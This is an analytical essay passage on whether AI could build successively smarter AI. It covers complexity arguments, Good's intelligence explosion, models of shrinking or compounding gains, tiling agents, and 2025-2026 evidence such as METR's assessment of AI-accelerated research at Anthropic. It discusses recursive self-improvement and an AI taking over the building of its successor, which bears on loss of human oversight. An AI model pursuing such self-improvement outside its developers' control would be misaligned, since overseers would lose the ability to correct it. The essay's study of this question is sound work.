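Yudkowsky calls this step a non sequitur. The theorem shows only that complexity is necessary for solving larger cases, not that it is sufficient. He says he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for every machine with up to 50 states.

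He adds that observation can't teach a closed mind any mathematics that it couldn't, in principle, discover alone. With unlimited memory and time, it could list every experience it might ever have, along with its reaction to each. The list would include seeing a brilliant proof appear in the sky. But real minds have limited time, so outside information can still help them with mathematics. A mathematician who reads a proof may save years of work.

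### What limit remains

Peter de Blanc, another member of SL4, had shown in June 2008 that Mahoney's original claim is false if taken literally. He imagined a machine that copies itself and raises the model number by one each time. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines can be no more complex than the first. Some copy must therefore be the first that is more complex than the original. The machine that made this copy is no more complex than the original, so it has produced a machine more complex than itself.

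The growth is very slow. A description of the nth machine needs only a description of the first and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so the millionth copy needs only about 20 bits more than the first. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, cites a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of a self-improving program's nth version also grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is too pessimistic if knowledge includes skill at Go, since a program can become much better at using the information it already has.

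Yampolskiy also gives an argument by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself into a version that can. The original could then solve the problem by rewriting itself first, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve, however long it takes". In that sense, an untrained AlphaGo Zero could beat Lee Sedol if it spent three days training before its first move, but it couldn't do this in a match with two hours for each player.

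A closed system still cannot solve some problems. Yudkowsky's example is the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the longest time that any machine with a given number of states can run before it stops. As the number of states increases, the answers grow faster than any function a program can calculate. He accepts that, if the known laws of physics are true, a self-improving mind without senses should not be able to solve the problem for 100 states. This limit is so far above human ability that it gives no reason to doubt people can build something smarter than themselves.

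Facts about the world impose a more practical limit. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a later version of the objection, that a program must be more complex to predict the world better. The post points out that a bad predictor can be very complex, since describing all its mistakes may take a lot of information. One commenter gave the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores a hundred measured points along the ball's path and joins them with straight lines may be longer and less accurate than one that uses the equation for the curve. But another commenter noted that a program must be very complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

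Thought can't always replace outside information. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so somebody who looks through it gains about 226 bits. A program with no outside input can't work out the order by thinking, however capable it becomes. Designing a car and treating a patient also require outside information, but Go doesn't, because its rules settle everything that matters in the game.

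The limit applies only while the system is closed, and the system does not have to stay closed. In reply to de Blanc, Thomas McCabe observed that the input to any real device is enormously complex, and concluded that the issue was moot.

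## From one smarter mind to a chain of them

Deep Blue never designed a better chess computer. For one smarter creation to lead to a chain of them, in which each machine designs the next, four separate claims have to be true:

1. A mind can build something better than itself at one task.
2. A mind can build something better than itself in general.
3. The thing it builds can do the same again.
4. The gains do not shrink from one step to the next.

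Yudkowsky's essay establishes only that people can design something that outperforms them at a particular task, and Deep Blue is enough to show that. The essay also makes it easier to imagine designing a mind that is smarter across many tasks, since a designer who doesn't need to foresee a program's chess moves may not need to foresee a broader mind's ideas either. But nobody had built such a mind in 2008. In later work, Yudkowsky took up whether the process could repeat and how large the gains would be.

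A chain doesn't strictly need general ability. A program that could only design AI programs, but did that better than people, could still build its own successor.

The best-known argument for a chain relies on general ability. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this argument implicitly assumes the design step repeats, with the first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better at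 AI research than the last.

The first repetition nearly follows from Good's definition. If people could build the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, it should be able to build something better than itself. But a better designer doesn't always produce a better design. If a beginner writes a program that never loses at noughts and crosses, a brilliant programmer could write one faster, but hers wouldn't do any better against perfect opponents. Nobody has found a ceiling like this for minds in general, and if one exists it might be far above human ability, but Good assumes that it isn't close to human ability when he writes "unquestionably".

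### Whether the gains shrink

Even endless improvement may not amount to much. Suppose, for illustration, that ability can be measured in units and the first machine exceeds its builders by 10. If each later gain is half the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. Every machine in this chain designs a better one, but after ten steps the improvements are too small to matter. If each later gain is instead 1.2 times the last, the total is about 260 after ten steps and almost 1,900 after twenty.

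In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the last, then for any r other than 1

total after n steps = g(rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1).

When r is below 1, the total can never exceed g / (1 − r). With a first gain of 10 units and r at 0.99, that limit is 1,000 units. Good's intelligence explosion requires gains that don't shrink, but machines could still leave human intelligence far behind, as he predicted, if the gains shrank slowly enough.

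The time each step takes also matters. If the first step takes a year and each later step takes twice as long as the one before, ten steps take 1,023 years. Progress would then look like stagnation, even if each gain were a fifth larger than the one before.

On 1 December 2008, a month after the essay, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at developing other processes, if turned on itself, should either stall or improve explosively ("flatline, or FOOM"). He thought it extremely unlikely that the result would look like progress on a human scale. His post is in the book of his debate with Hanson, and *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes it.

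His reason was that human researchers have made progress with brains that stay much the same, whereas an AI that improves its own methods changes the researcher too. In the illustration, steady progress requires r to be almost exactly 1. The process fizzles out if r is clearly lower and runs away if it is clearly higher. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, fizzled out. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including those it used to make revisions, but it eventually ran out of useful changes.

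The argument is weaker if r can change. Its value might start above 1 while easy improvements last, then fall below 1 as they run out. The result would be a burst of progress followed by a plateau. Depending on how long each step took, people might experience this as a few decades of fast but ordinary technological change.

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky recast the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system can use its thinking to get faster hardware or better methods, which let it do more thinking, and the return is how much it gains for the effort it puts in. He discussed evidence from human evolution, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs, and he wanted both sides to state their expected growth curves precisely enough that historical evidence could contradict them.

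He thought human evolution suggested good returns, because natural selection kept improving our ancestors' brains over a few million years without each improvement taking longer and longer. If a blind process could do this without itself improving, a designer that does improve should do more. This assumes that improvements to AI are about as plentiful as improvements to brains were, which nobody has shown.

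### The threshold for builders

The chain might also fail to start. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested, in lectures published after his death, that there is a critical size for machines that build other machines. Machines below that size can only build simpler ones, while machines above it can build others more complex and more capable than themselves, and the process can become explosive. He noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, whereas living things have had descendants more complicated than themselves.

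Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, has said that humans only assume they are above this threshold. That is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the essay as proof that people can build a mind generally smarter than their own. Deep Blue shows only that people are above the threshold for building chess programs, which can't build anything themselves.

However, whether people are above the threshold probably depends on their tools and on how much earlier generations have left them, not just on their brains. Human brains were much the same in 1900 as in 1997, but nobody could have built Deep Blue in 1900, because there were no computers to run it. Natural selection, which has no intelligence, produced human minds, though it took billions of years.

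Each machine in a chain also needs a reason to trust the next one without predicting its choices. In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove the action serves its goal. If its successor follows the same rule, the agent can apparently approve it without foreseeing its actions, since the successor will have proved that each one is good. But the agent then has to believe that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent proof system of the usual strength can't prove this about itself in general. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker proof system, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one, and so on down the chain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle but no full solution. The obstacle applies to agents that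 act only on proof, whereas today's developers rely mostly on tests.

### Minds or civilizations

Some critics accept that smarter machines are possible but deny that a single mind could build one. In the 2008 debate, Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that Hanson's imaginary company of self-improving tools had even a tiny chance of dominating most industries. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the company would have to be doing something as important as the invention of animal brains or human brains. On 15 November Hanson gave a reason to doubt that any small group could do this. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up among a large community of people who make and use the tools.

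If Hanson is right, an AI merely smarter than any one engineer couldn't take over the work of building its successor. It would have to replace a whole community, or at least speed one up.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made a stronger version of the argument in a 2017 essay. He observed that billions of humans have lived and none has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He thought civilization might eventually do so, because it accumulates knowledge over thousands of years, but he saw no sign that an individual could.

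The failure of billions of people to design a smarter mind is weaker evidence than it sounds. Almost none of them tried, and none had an electronic computer until the 1940s. Arthur Samuel came close in a narrow way when he wrote a checkers program that learned to beat him. He is not a counterexample to Chollet, who was talking about general intelligence, and he relied on a computer that IBM had built. Still, his case shows how much one person can do with what civilization provides.

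Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in December 2017 and again cited Deep Blue, this time to show that a civilization can build something that surpasses it. This seems right for chess. Deep Blue played only Kasparov, but a large group of people doesn't necessarily play better than one strong player. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

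But the example of Deep Blue doesn't address Chollet's point about who does the building. Its makers had IBM's chips, a grandmaster's help and decades of other people's research on computer chess. Deep Blue shows that a built system can beat civilization at chess, but not that a lone mind can build such a system.

A chain of smarter machines may not depend on one mind working alone. An AI that designs its successor would have access to what people have written, and its owners could run many copies of it at once. They could also use it alongside human researchers, as they do now. Progress would then depend on how much each machine adds to the work of the whole community, and whether the next one adds more.

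### AI in the building of AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early case of a language model improving the process that made it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to code, an automatic test scores the results, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

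The mathematical result is more evidence that people can build something better than themselves at one task. The faster training is relevant to whether what they built can in turn build something better than itself, but the saving was only 1 per cent, or one day in a training run of 100 days. People also chose the problem, wrote the test and did nearly all the other work of building the next Gemini.

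By 2026 AI was doing much more of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of that year, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Anthropic's model Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It was much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue, which Anthropic describes as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

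METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

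The more exact figure is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the models, did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

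These findings are the best evidence so far that AI can help repeat the feat of building a better AI, but they don't show that it can do so alone. Chan and Huamani report that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. The findings also don't establish the claim about general ability, because METR was unsure how far the gains extend to messy work that is hard to grade.

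It is harder to tell whether the gains are shrinking, because a pace can double once and then stay there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

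In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that the gains must already be growing in one respect. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve at more than twice the old rate for overall progress to become twice as fast. For example, if half of the old progress came from algorithms, their rate of improvement has to triple.

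Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour).

Researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast to improve algorithms two or three times as fast with the same computing power for experiments. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so AI must speed up researchers more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now speeds them up by a factor of about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

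The factor of 10 depends heavily on her assumptions. If experiments matter more than labour, researchers would need an even larger speed-up. AI's contribution has apparently been growing, but much of that growth goes into offsetting the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Chollet had made a similar point about science, which he thought progressed roughly linearly even as the number of researchers grew exponentially. Good's explosion requires AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty.

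A doubling over a year is also much closer to human-scale progress than to a flatline or an explosion. Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction was about a process working on itself, and people still choose the goals and do some of the most important work, so the doubling doesn't yet refute it.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by 15 July.

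Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at two years of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a pace or by expecting it. On 10 November 2026 it said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

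Anthropic's statement is therefore a forecast, and it bears mainly on whether the gains will hold up. The policy has a separate test of whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is closer to the question of whether a product can repeat the feat by itself. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic says the model doesn't seem close to this.

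It makes sense to use forecasts for a safety decision, because a company that waits for benchmark scores will learn of the gains only after the research that produced them. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a measured trend that the gains will continue. As Zinner notes, Anthropic's filing also names no models and gives no size or date for the expected speed-up.
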